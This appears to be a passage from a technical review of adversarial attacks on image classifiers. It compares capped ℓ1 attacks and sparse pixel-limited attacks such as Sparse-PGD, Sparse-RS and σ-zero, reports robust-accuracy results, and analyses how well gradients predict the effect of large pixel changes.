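These attacks choose how many coordinates to move in a step, but they are still free to make large changes to a few of them. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, took that freedom away. They kept the ℓ1 budget B and added a cap c on every coordinate, so the attacker must satisfy

$$\sum_i |\delta_i| \le B, \qquad \max_i |\delta_i| \le c, \qquad 0 \le x_i + \delta_i \le 1.$$

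With a limit on total change of B = 4 and a cap of 16/255 per coordinate, an attack has to change at least 64 coordinates to reach the limit. With a cap of 2/255, it has to change at least 510.

Shirian and colleagues ran ℓ1-APGD, SLIDE and FMN (which looks for the smallest successful change) on six models with standard training. Four of the models classify CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, and two classify ImageNet. The main limits on total change were 4 for the CIFAR images and 20 for ImageNet, and each attack ran for 100 steps. For each of the 18 pairs of attack and model, they looked for the tightest of six caps, from 64/255 down to 2/255, that kept at least 95% of the attack's uncapped success rate.

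A cap of 32/255 or tighter was enough in all 18 cases. At the selected caps, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success, while the median peak change fell by about 80%. Effective support, which applies the formula for effective dimension to the sizes of the changes, nearly tripled. The selection rule guarantees at least 95% of the success, so the 97% is partly a product of the method. The tightness of the caps is more informative. The median cap was 8/255, but it rose to 32/255 when Shirian and colleagues required the attacks to keep 99% of their success.

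The table shows some of the results, including two for adversarially trained models.

| Model | Attack | Tightest cap keeping 95% | Success, no cap | Success, capped | Fall in median peak change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ℓ1-APGD | 16/255 | 96.04% | 92.65% | 80% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | SLIDE | 32/255 | 89.31% | 88.09% | 48% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | ℓ1-APGD | 2/255 | 97.38% | 98.26% | 97% |
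| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ℓ1-APGD | 4/255 | 89.03% | 84.99% | 97% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | ℓ1-APGD | 4/255 | 63.50% | 67.25% | 96% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ1 | ℓ1-APGD | 32/255 | 8.65% | 8.35% | 51% |
| CIFAR-10, XCiT trained against ℓ∞ | ℓ1-APGD | none | 28.50% | – | – |

The peaks might have fallen only because the capped attacks used less of their budget. To check, Shirian and colleagues reran the uncapped attack on each image where the capped attack had succeeded, limiting it to the total change the capped attack had used. For ℓ1-APGD on the ImageNet ResNet-50, adding the cap lowered the median peak from 0.457 to 0.016 and raised the effective support from 215 to 1,770. The cap had therefore spread the same total change over more coordinates. The capped images were also closer to the originals by two learned measures of visual difference.

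Attacks succeed more often when they enforce the cap during the search than when their changes are clipped afterward. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with a cap of 16/255, ℓ1-APGD succeeded on 92.21% of images when it optimized under the cap, but on only 46.72% when Shirian and colleagues ran it without the cap and then clipped the changes to the same limit. For FMN, the figures were 91.94% and 3.83%. Clipping removes part of the change without compensating elsewhere, and FMN's changes are already close to the smallest that work, so removing even a little can make them fail.

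Results were less uniform on adversarially trained models. On both XCiT models, transformers trained against ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, even the loosest cap, 64/255, reduced ℓ1-APGD's success by more than 5% of its uncapped level, as did every other cap. SLIDE kept 95% of its success on the same two models with caps of 64/255 and 4/255. However, its uncapped runs used the original two-stage projection and its capped runs used the exact one, which may have offset some of the loss from the cap. Success rates on robust models are also low, so the 5% loss that separates passing from failing can be a small number of images. For the model trained against ℓ1 attacks, it is about 38 images out of 8,706.

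### Why a tighter cap sometimes helped

On the ImageNet transformer ViT-B/16, ℓ1-APGD succeeded on 63.50% of images without a cap, 78.75% with a cap of 32/255 and 67.25% with a cap of 4/255. Every change that satisfies a cap also satisfies the ordinary ℓ1 limit, so a perfect attack could never do better with a cap than without one. The uncapped search must therefore have failed to find successful changes that it was allowed to make.

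Shirian and colleagues tested this explanation on 700 images with the ImageNet ResNet-50. One run of ℓ1-APGD succeeded on 88.71% without a cap and 92.71% with a cap of 64/255. Keeping the highest-loss result of five runs raised these rates to 92.43% and 94.43%, which halved the gap from 4 to 2 percentage points. Since a gap remained, the cap seems to guide the search as well as restrict it. One plausible reason is that it stops the attack from committing much of its budget to a few coordinates based on early gradients.

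This weakens the headline figure in at least one case. On ViT-B/16, the 67.25% success at 4/255 is 106% of the uncapped result but only 85% of what the same attack achieved at 32/255. The gap also suggests that an ℓ1 test can easily be strengthened by running the attack under several caps and counting every success. This can only lower the measured robust accuracy, and on ViT-B/16 a single extra run would have lowered it considerably.

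### When concentration helps

Changing one coordinate per step has the clearest advantage when the budget is very small. Korotkova and Katrutsa (2025), in *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks*, compared Frank-Wolfe with a PGD attack that spread its changes over most of the image. On logistic regression for MNIST, with an ℓ1 budget of 0.5, one Frank-Wolfe step changed a single coordinate and cut accuracy from 92.68% to 87.22%, while one PGD step cut it only to 92.64%. Two more Frank-Wolfe steps lowered accuracy by only another 0.01 points, as expected for a linear model, where the first step already finds roughly the best change.

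The pattern was the same on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-56 with a budget of 64/255, or about 0.25, for the whole image. Ten Frank-Wolfe steps changed 2.8 coordinates on average and left 92.08% accuracy, while PGD changed 2,957 and left 94.19%, barely below the original 94.37%. Near the original image, spreading the change evenly raises the loss by only the average derivative per unit of budget, rather than the largest. Neither attack lowered accuracy much, however. Variants of Frank-Wolfe that add momentum or can undo earlier choices did no better, leaving 92.13% and 92.10%.

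At a budget of 4 or more, no single coordinate can absorb the whole change, and spreading it out barely lowers the success rate of attacks on standard models. Spread-out changes may still do less damage. Suppose an attack could lower the margin by 3 when lowering it by 1 is enough to change the label. A cap that halved the damage would then not change the success rate. The results fit this explanation, because when Shirian and colleagues doubled the budget, the tightest acceptable cap became tighter in 10 of the 18 combinations and looser in none. Success rates near 96% are too close to the maximum to show how much strength an attack has lost.

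An ℓ1 limit does not guarantee the sparsest attack. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, tested ℓp limits with p between 1 and 2 on nine model designs and four datasets. For each limit, they chose the budget that cut accuracy to a third of its original value, then measured how unequal the changes were across coordinates. One of their measures is 0 when all changes have the same size and 1 when only one coordinate changes. On average, sparsity peaked at around p = 1.3.

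The choice of algorithm explains much of this result. Duhme and colleagues used ℓ1-APGD at p = 1 and an adaptive Frank-Wolfe attack for every higher p. At p = 1.01, where the limit is almost the same as the ℓ1 limit, Frank-Wolfe changed fewer pixels than ℓ1-APGD on most models. They set the budgets to make all the attacks equally effective, so the study can't show which norm gives the strongest attack.

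The best number of coordinates to change depended on how the model was trained. After adversarial training with p drawn at random between 1 and 2, attacks near p = 1 had to change a larger share of the pixels, in some cases almost the whole image. In Croce and Hein's results, too, the three models on which SLIDE did best with 92 coordinates per step had all been trained against ℓ1 attacks, two of them against other norms as well. ℓ1-APGD most needed large changes to a few coordinates on the XCiT models, which had been trained against small changes to every coordinate. No one varied the training limit while holding the model and the attack fixed, so this remains a pattern across separate experiments. It suggests that concentrating the change on a few coordinates helps most against models trained to resist dense changes, which are the models that look strongest under PGD with an ℓ∞ limit.

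## Contests under a pixel-count limit: gradient attacks against random search

When an attack can change only a limited number of pixels, neither gradient attacks nor random search is always stronger, and testing with the weaker one can badly overstate a model's robustness. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compared the leading attack of each kind. On an ImageNet XCiT transformer with a 50-pixel limit, robust accuracy was 30.5% under the gradient attack Sparse-PGD and 40.3% under the random search Sparse-RS. On a CIFAR-10 model trained against Sparse-PGD, with a 20-pixel limit, it was about 75% under Sparse-PGD and 35% under Sparse-RS.

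### Why PGD does not carry over

PGD changes an image gradually, which is hard under a pixel-count limit because the set of allowed changes is not convex. Once the attack has changed the maximum of k pixels, it must restore one of them completely before it can change another at all.

Croce and Hein, in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019), adapted PGD to this limit anyway. Their version, PGD₀, takes a gradient step on every pixel and then projects onto the allowed set. If v_i is the proposed change to pixel i and c_i is the same change clipped to the valid range, the projection gives each pixel the value

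$$\phi_i = \|v_i\|^2 - \|v_i - c_i\|^2.$$

PGD₀ keeps the k pixels with the largest φ_i and resets the others to their original colours. If no clipping is needed, φ_i is the squared size of the change to pixel i, so PGD₀ keeps the k largest changes.

The projection gives the permitted image closest to the proposed one, but not necessarily a good attack. Suppose the budget is one pixel of a greyscale image, and PGD₀ has already changed pixel A by 0.50. The next gradient step would change A by another 0.02 and pixel B by 0.30, because B's derivative is now 15 times as large. Since 0.52² = 0.27 is larger than 0.30² = 0.09, the projection keeps the change to A and undoes the change to B. B can replace A only if a single step changes it by more than A has changed in total, so PGD₀ tends to keep the pixels it chose early.

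Large steps and restarts make PGD₀ less likely to get trapped in local maxima, but Zhong and Liu still consider it very likely. Gradients are also less reliable for changes as large as turning a black pixel white.

### From saliency maps to CornerSearch

Early sparse attacks mostly avoided this projection. The saliency-map attack, or JSMA, which Papernot and colleagues published in 2016, uses gradients to score how much changing each pixel would push the model toward a chosen wrong class. It changes the best-scoring pair of pixels, recomputes the scores and repeats. The number of possible pairs grows from about 307,000 in a 28 by 28 image to about 1.26 billion in a 224 by 224 image.

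In *SparseFool*, Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018) re-tested JSMA but left out ImageNet because of this computational load. They counted any wrong label as a success. On CIFAR-10, JSMA fooled a VGG-19 network on 98.12% of images, changing a median of 2.25% of the pixels, or about 23 of the 1,024. It fooled a ResNet-18 on 100% of images, with a median of 3.91%, or about 40 pixels. On MNIST, it fooled a small LeNet network on 95.73% of images, with a median of 38 pixels.

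The one-pixel attack, by Su, Vargas and Sakurai, showed that far fewer pixels can be enough. It needs only the model's outputs and searches by differential evolution, which keeps a population of candidates, each listing the positions and new colours of the pixels to change. The attack makes a new candidate by adding the scaled difference between two candidates to a third. The new candidate replaces an old one if it fools the model better.

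Modas and colleagues ran this attack on 100 images for each of the same three networks. They kept adding pixels until the attack succeeded, so its success rate was 100%. The median number of pixels was 1.5 on VGG-19 (0.15% of the image) and 2 on ResNet-18 (0.2%), so a single pixel was enough for about half of the images on VGG-19. On the LeNet, however, the median was 74 pixels, almost twice as many as JSMA needed. The attack was also slow, taking between 103 and 310 seconds per image on average.

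SparseFool, the attack that Modas and colleagues proposed, gives up some sparsity for speed. It has four steps:

1. Run DeepFool, an attack that looks for a small ℓ2 change, to find a nearby point on the boundary between two classes.
2. Treat the boundary as flat at that point and calculate how strongly each coordinate moves the image towards it.
3. Change the most effective coordinate until the image reaches the flat boundary or the coordinate reaches the end of its range. In the second case, continue with the next most effective coordinate.
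4. If the label hasn't changed, because the real boundary is curved, repeat from the new point.

Suppose a linear classifier's score must rise by 0.9 for an image to cross the decision boundary, and two coordinates raise it by 3 and 1 per unit of change. If the first can move by only 0.2, it adds 0.6, and the second has to move by 0.3 to make up the rest. Moving the most influential coordinate to its limit before moving the next gives the smallest total change, or ℓ1 distance, that crosses a linear boundary. SparseFool minimizes this distance as a substitute for the much harder problem of changing as few pixels as possible.

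A sparse attack has to keep pixel values within the valid range during its search. An ℓ1 version of DeepFool fooled an ImageNet VGG-16 on almost every image while changing 0.037% of the pixels, but its success rate fell to 13% when Modas and colleagues clipped the results to valid colours. SparseFool, which applies the limit as it searches, fooled four ImageNet networks on all 4,000 test images. It changed about 0.21% of the pixels and took seven seconds per image. On the two CIFAR-10 networks, it was about 270 times as fast as the one-pixel attack but changed 11 to 13 pixels instead of about two.

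Croce and Hein showed that a search without gradients could find sparser changes than SparseFool. Their attack, CornerSearch, first tries setting each pixel to each of the eight extreme colours, in which every channel is either 0 or 1. This takes 8,192 trials for a CIFAR-10 image. The attack ranks these one-pixel changes by how far they move the scores towards a wrong class, then draws random combinations from the top 100, favouring higher-ranked changes. The best has a 1.99% chance per draw and the hundredth has 0.01%. If no combination of two pixels works, CornerSearch tries three, then four, up to 50.

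On one CIFAR-10 network, CornerSearch needed a median of 2 pixels, against 12 for SparseFool and 47 for JSMA. On MNIST, the medians were 7, 12 and 46. Because of its 50-pixel cap, CornerSearch failed on a few images, with success rates of 99.56% on CIFAR-10 and 97.38% on MNIST. The ranking is slow for large images, since a 224 by 224 photograph requires about 401,000 trials before the attack combines any pixels. On a simplified version of ImageNet, CornerSearch took about 55 times as long as SparseFool.

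PGD₀ was an alternative that required much less computation. It beat SparseFool at fixed pixel counts on both small datasets, and on MNIST it was the strongest attack tested for budgets of four pixels or more. But on the simplified ImageNet with 100 pixels, it succeeded on only 39.3% of images, compared with 49.4% for SparseFool and 64.0% for CornerSearch.

### Sparse-PGD: a mask and magnitudes

Sparse-PGD avoids freezing its choice of pixels by separating where to change the image from how much to change it. Zhong and Liu write the change as δ = p ⊙ m, where p holds a possible change for every pixel and m is a mask with a 1 for each pixel the attack changes and a 0 for the rest. Each pixel also has a continuous score that determines whether it enters the mask.

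1. Start with random magnitudes and random scores.
2. Set the mask to 1 for the k pixels with the highest scores and to 0 elsewhere.
3. Add the masked change to the image and compute the gradient of the loss.
4. Move the magnitudes by a fixed step in the direction of the gradient's sign, and clip them to the valid range.
5. Raise the scores of pixels whose stored change should increase the loss, according to the gradient, and lower the others.
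6. If the mask has stayed the same for three steps in a row and the attack hasn't succeeded, replace all the scores with new random ones.

The scores carry over from one step to the next, unlike the changes that PGD₀ resets. If pixel A's score stays at 0.6 while pixel B's starts at 0.1 and rises by 0.2 per step, B replaces A in the mask after three steps.

The mask jumps between 0 and 1, so it has no useful derivative. In step 5, Sparse-PGD instead uses the derivative of a smooth S-shaped function of the score. Small changes in the scores often leave the mask unchanged, so the attack also needs the random resets in step 6.

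Step 4 has two versions. The projected gradient is zero outside the mask, so the attack updates the magnitudes only of pixels inside it. The unprojected version multiplies the gradient by the smooth function instead of the mask. Because that function is always positive and step 4 uses only the gradient's sign, the attack updates every pixel's magnitude. When a pixel later enters the mask, earlier steps have already adjusted its magnitude. Zhong and Liu describe the projected version as better at improving the current choice of pixels and the unprojected version as better at exploring new ones.

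In the main Sparse-PGD comparison, at least one version of Sparse-PGD was stronger than PGD₀ and SparseFool on all 15 CIFAR-10 models, with a limit of 20 pixels. On one model trained against ℓ2 attacks, robust accuracy was 17.2% under PGD₀ and 5.8% under unprojected Sparse-PGD. Sparse-PGD also works fairly well in short runs, which makes it practical for adversarial training. Zhong and Liu used 20 steps per batch and found Sparse-RS too weak at that length to be useful.

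### Sparse-RS: random swaps that survive only if they help

*Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2022) uses no gradients. The attack begins with k random pixels, each set to a random extreme colour. It then restores some of them, changes the same number of new random pixels and queries the model. If the loss improves, the attack keeps the new set; otherwise it goes back to the old one.

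The attack swaps fewer pixels at a time as the run goes on. With a budget of 20 pixels and an initial fraction of 0.8, it starts by swapping 16 pixels at a time, then 8, 4, 2 and finally 1. Every candidate changes exactly k pixels to valid colours, so the attack never needs a projection.

Random search needs to keep its improvements. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* illustrates this with a simplified image of 1,024 pixels, 50 of which help the attacker. The attacker may change 20 pixels and needs ten helpful ones. Drawing a new random set of 20 each time succeeds less than once in 70 million draws. If the attacker instead swaps one pixel at a time and keeps every swap that adds a helpful pixel, success takes about 300 steps on average. Real pixels aren't simply helpful or unhelpful, but the example shows how random search can work without information about which pixels to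 change.

Croce and colleagues tested their attack on two ImageNet networks with standard training, allowing it up to 50 changed pixels and 10,000 queries. The table gives robust accuracy.

| Attack | Uses gradients | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A version of JSMA | yes | 57.4% | 60.4% |
| PGD₀ | yes | 13.0% | 18.8% |
| CornerSearch, 600,000 queries | no | 18.0% | 28.0% |
| Sparse-RS | no | 1.8% | 4.2% |

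Sparse-RS was the strongest attack at a limit of 50 pixels, which is 0.1% of the image. With 150 pixels, it fooled the VGG-16 on every image the network had classified correctly, using an average of 171 queries and a median of 25.

Random search is also useful when gradients take too much computation. The digit classifier ABS solves an optimization problem for every prediction, so its designers had tested it only with gradient-free attacks. With a budget of 12 pixels, their attack caused an error rate of 31% on 100 images, and Sparse-RS raised it to 55%.

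### σ-zero and GreedyPixel

Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS are fixed-budget attacks, which ask whether k pixels are enough to fool the model. Minimum-change attacks look for the smallest successful change instead. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2025), in *σ-zero*, describe one that minimizes a smooth stand-in for the number of changed coordinates:

$$\hat{\ell}_0(\delta) = \sum_i \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2 + \sigma}, \qquad \sigma = 0.001.$$

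A change of 0.5 counts as 0.996, almost a full coordinate, while a change of 0.01 counts as 0.09. The sum of these values over all coordinates has a useful gradient, unlike an exact count. The attack divides the sum by the number of coordinates and adds a loss term. This term equals the margin plus 1 while the classifier is right and zero once it is wrong, so the attack then has only the sum to reduce.

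Each step moves the change against the gradient of this objective, clips it to the valid range and resets to zero any coordinate whose change is below a threshold. The threshold starts at 0.3. It rises when the current image fools the model, to make the change sparser, and falls when it doesn't, to let the attack recover. The step size shrinks over the run, and σ-zero returns the sparsest successful change it found.

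The smooth count alone isn't enough because it leaves many tiny changes, and each still counts as a changed coordinate. On one CIFAR-10 model, Cinà and colleagues found that the full attack changed a median of 32 coordinates, while versions without the threshold changed more than 3,000 of the 3,072. On a robust ImageNet transformer, σ-zero needed a median of 23 coordinates, compared with 58 for FMN, the most effective of the fast attacks they tested against it.

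*GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) ranks an image's pixels by the size of the gradient and goes through them one by one. If the target's gradient isn't available, the attack can use a substitute model's. For each pixel, it tries all eight combinations of raising or lowering the three colour channels, and keeps the best one only if it reduces the loss.

On a CIFAR-10 network with standard training, GreedyPixel succeeded on 100% of images and an earlier sparse attack, BruSLe, on 98.7%. The comparison favours GreedyPixel because Wang and colleagues limited BruSLe to 10 pixels but let GreedyPixel keep adding pixels until it succeeded. GreedyPixel averaged 318 queries per image at eight queries per pixel, so it tried about 40 pixels per image, though it may not have changed all of them.

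### Sparse-AutoAttack and the head-to-head results

Zhong and Liu combined the two leading fixed-budget attacks into sparse-AutoAttack. It runs unprojected Sparse-PGD, then projected Sparse-PGD, then Sparse-RS, for up to 10,000 steps each. Like AutoAttack, it runs each later attack only on the images that the earlier ones failed to fool. Unlike AutoAttack, it doesn't use momentum, adaptive step sizes or DLR loss, because none of these helped under a pixel-count limit.

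*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* ran the three members and several other attacks on the same images, giving each attack 10,000 steps or queries. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent for some of the models. "Projected" and "unprojected" refer to the two versions of Sparse-PGD.

| Model | Pixels | Projected | Unprojected | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack | σ-zero | PGD₀ | GreedyPixel |
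|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard training | 5 | 8.7 | 18.6 | 6.8 | 5.7 | 26.7 | 23.5 | 61.1 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, trained against ℓ∞ | 20 | 10.0 | 14.6 | 9.2 | 7.6 | 23.4 | 21.4 | 50.5 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, trained against ℓ2 | 20 | 6.3 | 5.8 | 10.9 | 4.7 | 26.9 | 15.1 | 58.4 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against Sparse-PGD | 20 | 75.4 | 75.0 | 35.2 | 35.2 | 78.4 | 75.7 | 73.5 |
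| ImageNet ResNet-50, standard training | 50 | 3.7 | 21.9 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 5.7 | 48.2 | 42.2 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, trained against ℓ∞ | 50 | 10.6 | 12.7 | 9.3 | 7.6 | 6.9 | 29.7 | 31.5 |
| ImageNet XCiT, trained against ℓ∞ | 50 | 30.5 | 33.3 | 40.3 | 28.4 | 37.2 | 55.1 | 58.6 |

Some of these gaps are too small to mean much. On the ImageNet ResNet-50 trained against ℓ∞ attacks, for example, projected Sparse-PGD left only 13 more of the 1,000 images unbroken than Sparse-RS did. The gaps on the XCiT and on the model trained against Sparse-PGD are far larger.

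Sparse-PGD tends to do better relative to Sparse-RS when the attacker can change more pixels. Across the five ImageNet models, the better of Sparse-PGD's two versions beat Sparse-RS on one model with 20 pixels, on three with 50 and on all five with 100. On the XCiT model, its lead grew from 3.2 percentage points with 20 pixels to 9.8 with 50 and 18.2 with 100. Zhong and Liu saw a similar trend on CIFAR-10 and suggest that a low pixel limit leaves fewer combinations of pixels to search, which suits random search.

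Allowing more pixels helps a gradient attack little, though, if the gradient is misleading. On the CIFAR-10 model trained against Sparse-PGD, Sparse-RS cut robust accuracy to 73.0% with 5 pixels and 19.5% with 30. The better version of Sparse-PGD cut it only to 80.1% and 72.0%. Testing this model only with the attack used to train it would have greatly overstated its robustness, a danger Carlini and colleagues had warned of.

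### Counting the cost

Ten thousand steps take more computation in Sparse-PGD than in Sparse-RS. If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, each Sparse-PGD step takes as much computation as three Sparse-RS queries, so a full run is equivalent to 30,000 queries. Part of Sparse-PGD's lead on the XCiT may come from this extra computation, especially as Zhong and Liu found that Sparse-RS was still improving after 10,000 queries. Extra computation can't explain Sparse-RS's 40-point win on the model trained against Sparse-PGD, because Sparse-RS used only a third as much.

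Comparing running times gives a different result. On one graphics processor, 10,000 steps on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images took 117 to 172 seconds with projected Sparse-PGD and 277 to 423 seconds with the official Sparse-RS code, depending on the model. The forward-pass count is a fairer measure of the algorithms because it doesn't depend on how efficient the code is, but a tester with limited hardware may care more about running time.

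Sparse-AutoAttack can use up to seven units per step, three for each version of Sparse-PGD and one for Sparse-RS. The benefit of combining them depends on the model. On the CIFAR-10 model trained against ℓ∞ attacks, combining the three lowered robust accuracy to 7.6%, from 9.2% under the best single attack. On the model trained against Sparse-PGD, the two gradient attacks used six of the seven units and added almost nothing to what Sparse-RS found alone. As with AutoAttack, a tester can't know in advance which attacks will matter. The alternative is a single attack that combines their strengths, such as the gradient-guided random search that the same paper proposes.

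### Minimum-change attacks in a fixed-budget contest

σ-zero did much worse in this comparison than in its own paper. Cinà and colleagues compared it with PGD₀, Sparse-RS and both versions of Sparse-PGD on ten models (leaving PGD₀ out on ImageNet), and their tables show it with the highest or joint-highest success rate in 22 of 26 combinations of model and budget. On a robust ImageNet transformer with a budget of 100, it succeeded on 78.8% of images, compared with 66.3% for projected Sparse-PGD and 45.9% for Sparse-RS.

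Cinà and colleagues limited the number of changed coordinates, whereas the 2026 comparison limited the number of changed pixels. σ-zero treats 24 changed coordinates the same whether they are in 8 pixels or 24, but changing 8 pixels uses only a third as much of a pixel limit as changing 24. An attack designed for pixels can change all three colour channels of a pixel and still count as changing one pixel, but σ-zero isn't designed to group its changes this way.

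The comparisons also differed in when they stopped σ-zero. Cinà and colleagues stopped it as soon as it found a change within the budget, while the 2026 comparison let it keep minimizing the number of changed coordinates and then checked how many pixels it had changed. Cinà and colleagues also gave the gradient attacks 1,000 steps and Sparse-RS 2,000 queries, counting each step's forward and backward passes as one call each. If a backward pass counts as two calls, the gradient attacks had up to 3,000 calls each, 50% more than Sparse-RS.

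Even under a pixel-count limit, σ-zero was competitive on some ImageNet models. On the ResNet-50 trained against ℓ∞ attacks in the table, it left 6.9% robust accuracy, slightly less than the full sparse-AutoAttack did. One run of σ-zero also gives an estimate of robust accuracy for every budget, because it finds a small successful change for each image, while Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS need a separate run for each budget. However, σ-zero's estimates can be far too high. On the nine CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, it left between 19% and 37% robust accuracy with 20 pixels, where sparse-AutoAttack left between 5% and 14%.

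The results for GreedyPixel and PGD₀ also depend on how the evaluators set them up. In the 2026 comparison, they kept GreedyPixel within the limit by letting it consider only the k pixels with the largest gradients on the original image, so it could never replace a poorly chosen pixel. Wang and colleagues' version can recompute the ranking during a run.

PGD₀ left 48.2% robust accuracy on the standard ImageNet ResNet-50 in the 2026 comparison, but only 18.8% in Croce and colleagues' earlier test of a ResNet-50 with the same 50-pixel budget. Sparse-RS left similar robust accuracy in both, 5.3% and 4.2%, so a difference between the models is unlikely to explain the gap, but the step size might. The 2026 comparison lists a single setting for PGD₀, a total change of about 470 per step before projection. That averages 0.15 per coordinate over the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image, but only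 0.003 over the 150,528 coordinates of an ImageNet image. With steps that small, the attack can rarely swap a pixel it has already changed for a new one.

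## Measurements of when the gradient can be trusted for large pixel changes

Under a pixel-count limit, whether gradient attacks beat random search depends largely on how well the gradient predicts the effect of a large change, such as turning a pixel from black to white. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* bounds the error of this prediction, measures how reliable the gradient is on 17 image classifiers, and uses the results to design an attack called gradient-guided random search (GRS).

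### A bound on the prediction error

Suppose an attacker changes one pixel by v, a list of C numbers with one entry per colour channel. If g is the margin's gradient with respect to that pixel, the linear prediction is that the margin changes by g·v. This would be exact if the gradient stayed the same throughout the change. Let λ be the local curvature, meaning that the gradient changes by at most λ times the distance the pixel has moved. After a fraction t of the change, the gradient is off by at most λt‖v‖. Adding up the error over the whole change gives

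$$\big|\Delta m - g\cdot v\big| \;\le\; \int_0^1 \lambda\, t\, \|v\|^2\, dt \;=\; \frac{\lambda \|v\|^2}{2} \;\le\; \frac{\lambda C}{2}.$$

The last step holds because no channel can move by more than 1, so ‖v‖² is at most C. The error is at most 0.5λ for a greyscale pixel and 1.5λ for a colour pixel.

If a greyscale pixel has a derivative of −0.3 and a curvature of 1, the predicted fall in the margin for a change of 8/255 is 0.0094, with an error of at most 0.0005, or about 5%. For a change from black to white, the predicted fall is 0.3, but the error can be as large as 0.5, so the margin could fall by as much as 0.8 or rise by as much as 0.2.

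This problem affects dense attacks much less. Changing all 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it a Euclidean distance of 1.74, while changing one colour pixel completely moves it 1.73. If the curvature is the same in every direction, the two changes have nearly the same error bound. But if all derivatives are equal, the dense change has a predicted effect 32 times as large, so the same error is a much smaller fraction of it.

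The curvature therefore matters only relative to the gradient. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) uses this ratio to measure how nonlinear a network is, because multiplying all the scores by a constant changes the curvature but not the ratio.

Ranking pixels requires more accuracy than finding one that helps. A change is certain to lower the margin if its predicted fall exceeds its error bound, λC/2. One change is certain to lower the margin more than another only if the gap between their predicted falls exceeds the sum of their error bounds. If the predicted falls are 0.30 and 0.25 and each could be off by 0.05, both changes are certain to lower the margin, but either could lower it more.

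Measurements on real networks suggest that a full pixel change is well outside the range where the linear prediction is accurate. In *How Local Is Local Enough?*, Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026) tested seven trained image encoders, networks that turn a photograph into a list of features. They perturbed 1,000 ImageNet photographs in random directions and recorded the distance at which the change in the features first differed from the linear prediction by more than 10% in size or direction. The median distance was between 0.05 and 0.31 grey levels, depending on the encoder, where one grey level is a root-mean-square change of 1/255 per coordinate. Completely changing one pixel amounts to 1.1 grey levels by the same measure. The comparison is rough, because random directions spread the change over the whole image and the study measured features instead of a margin.

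The gradient can still be useful at a 10% departure, however. PGD often takes steps of 2/255, which are also outside this range, and still finds strong attacks. A sparse attack can likewise work despite an inaccurate prediction if the gradient still identifies good pixels and colours.

### How reliable the gradient is at a single pixel

To test this, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compared the predicted and true effects of pixel changes during the first 1,000 steps of a search, on partly changed images on which the attack had not yet succeeded. The table gives the results for 12 CIFAR-10 models and five ImageNet models. The two middle columns are rank correlations, which are 1 if the gradient puts the pixels in exactly the right order, 0 if its order is unrelated to the true one, and negative if its order tends to be reversed. The last column shows how often the gradient's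 signs gave the best of a new pixel's eight extreme colours, which random guessing would do 12.5% of the time.

| Models | Ranking pixels to add | Ranking pixels to remove | Best colour picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard training | 0.00 | 0.14 | 23% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ∞ (five) | 0.22 to 0.28 | 0.07 to 0.37 | 26–33% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ2 (four) | 0.11 to 0.27 | 0.36 to 0.44 | 30–36% |
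| CIFAR-10, trained against Sparse-PGD (two) | −0.24 and −0.17 | −0.15 and −0.14 | 13% and 11% |
| ImageNet, standard training | −0.17 | 0.43 | 21% |
| ImageNet, trained against ℓ∞ (four) | 0.06 to 0.12 | 0.63 to 0.65 | 15–23% |

The gradient is a poor guide to which pixels to add. The correlation never exceeds 0.28, and it is negative on the two models trained against Sparse-PGD and on the standard ImageNet model. The gradient is better at ranking pixels to remove (changed pixels that the attacker could restore without weakening the attack much) on 13 of the 17 models, and much better on ImageNet. But it is worse on four of the CIFAR-10 models trained against ℓ∞ attacks.

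According to the paper, the gradient is most reliable at a single pixel when only its sign is used. The signs pick the right colour more often than guessing on every model except the two trained against Sparse-PGD, but even at best they are wrong almost two thirds of the time.

The gradient can be especially unreliable for the pixels with the highest predicted benefit. On an ImageNet ResNet-18 trained against ℓ∞ attacks, adding a pixel from the top 0.1% was predicted to lower the margin by 0.074 on average, but raised it by 0.020. On one CIFAR-10 model trained against ℓ2 attacks, the top pixels lowered the margin, but only by about a fifth as much as predicted (0.110 instead of 0.564).

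The negative correlations on the models trained against Sparse-PGD make sense, since training made these models resistant to the changes their gradients point to. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) found an extreme case in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* when they trained a CIFAR-10 model on one-step Sparse-PGD attacks. The one-step attack raised the model's accuracy from 77.5% on unaltered images to 90.4%, but its robust accuracy under sparse-AutoAttack was 0%.

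Zhong and colleagues blame the choice of pixels rather than the size of the changes. When they scaled the one-step changes down to between 10% and 80% of their size, accuracy never fell below 69.1%, and sparse-AutoAttack found changes that were far from the one-step changes. The scaling test didn't include other colours for the same pixels, so the colours may also have been wrong.

Zhong and Liu attributed Sparse-PGD's failures to the allowed set not being convex, which means that projection often pushes the attack away from the direction of the gradient. This can't be the whole explanation, because the correlations in the table involve no projection and are still negative on the two models where Sparse-PGD does worst.

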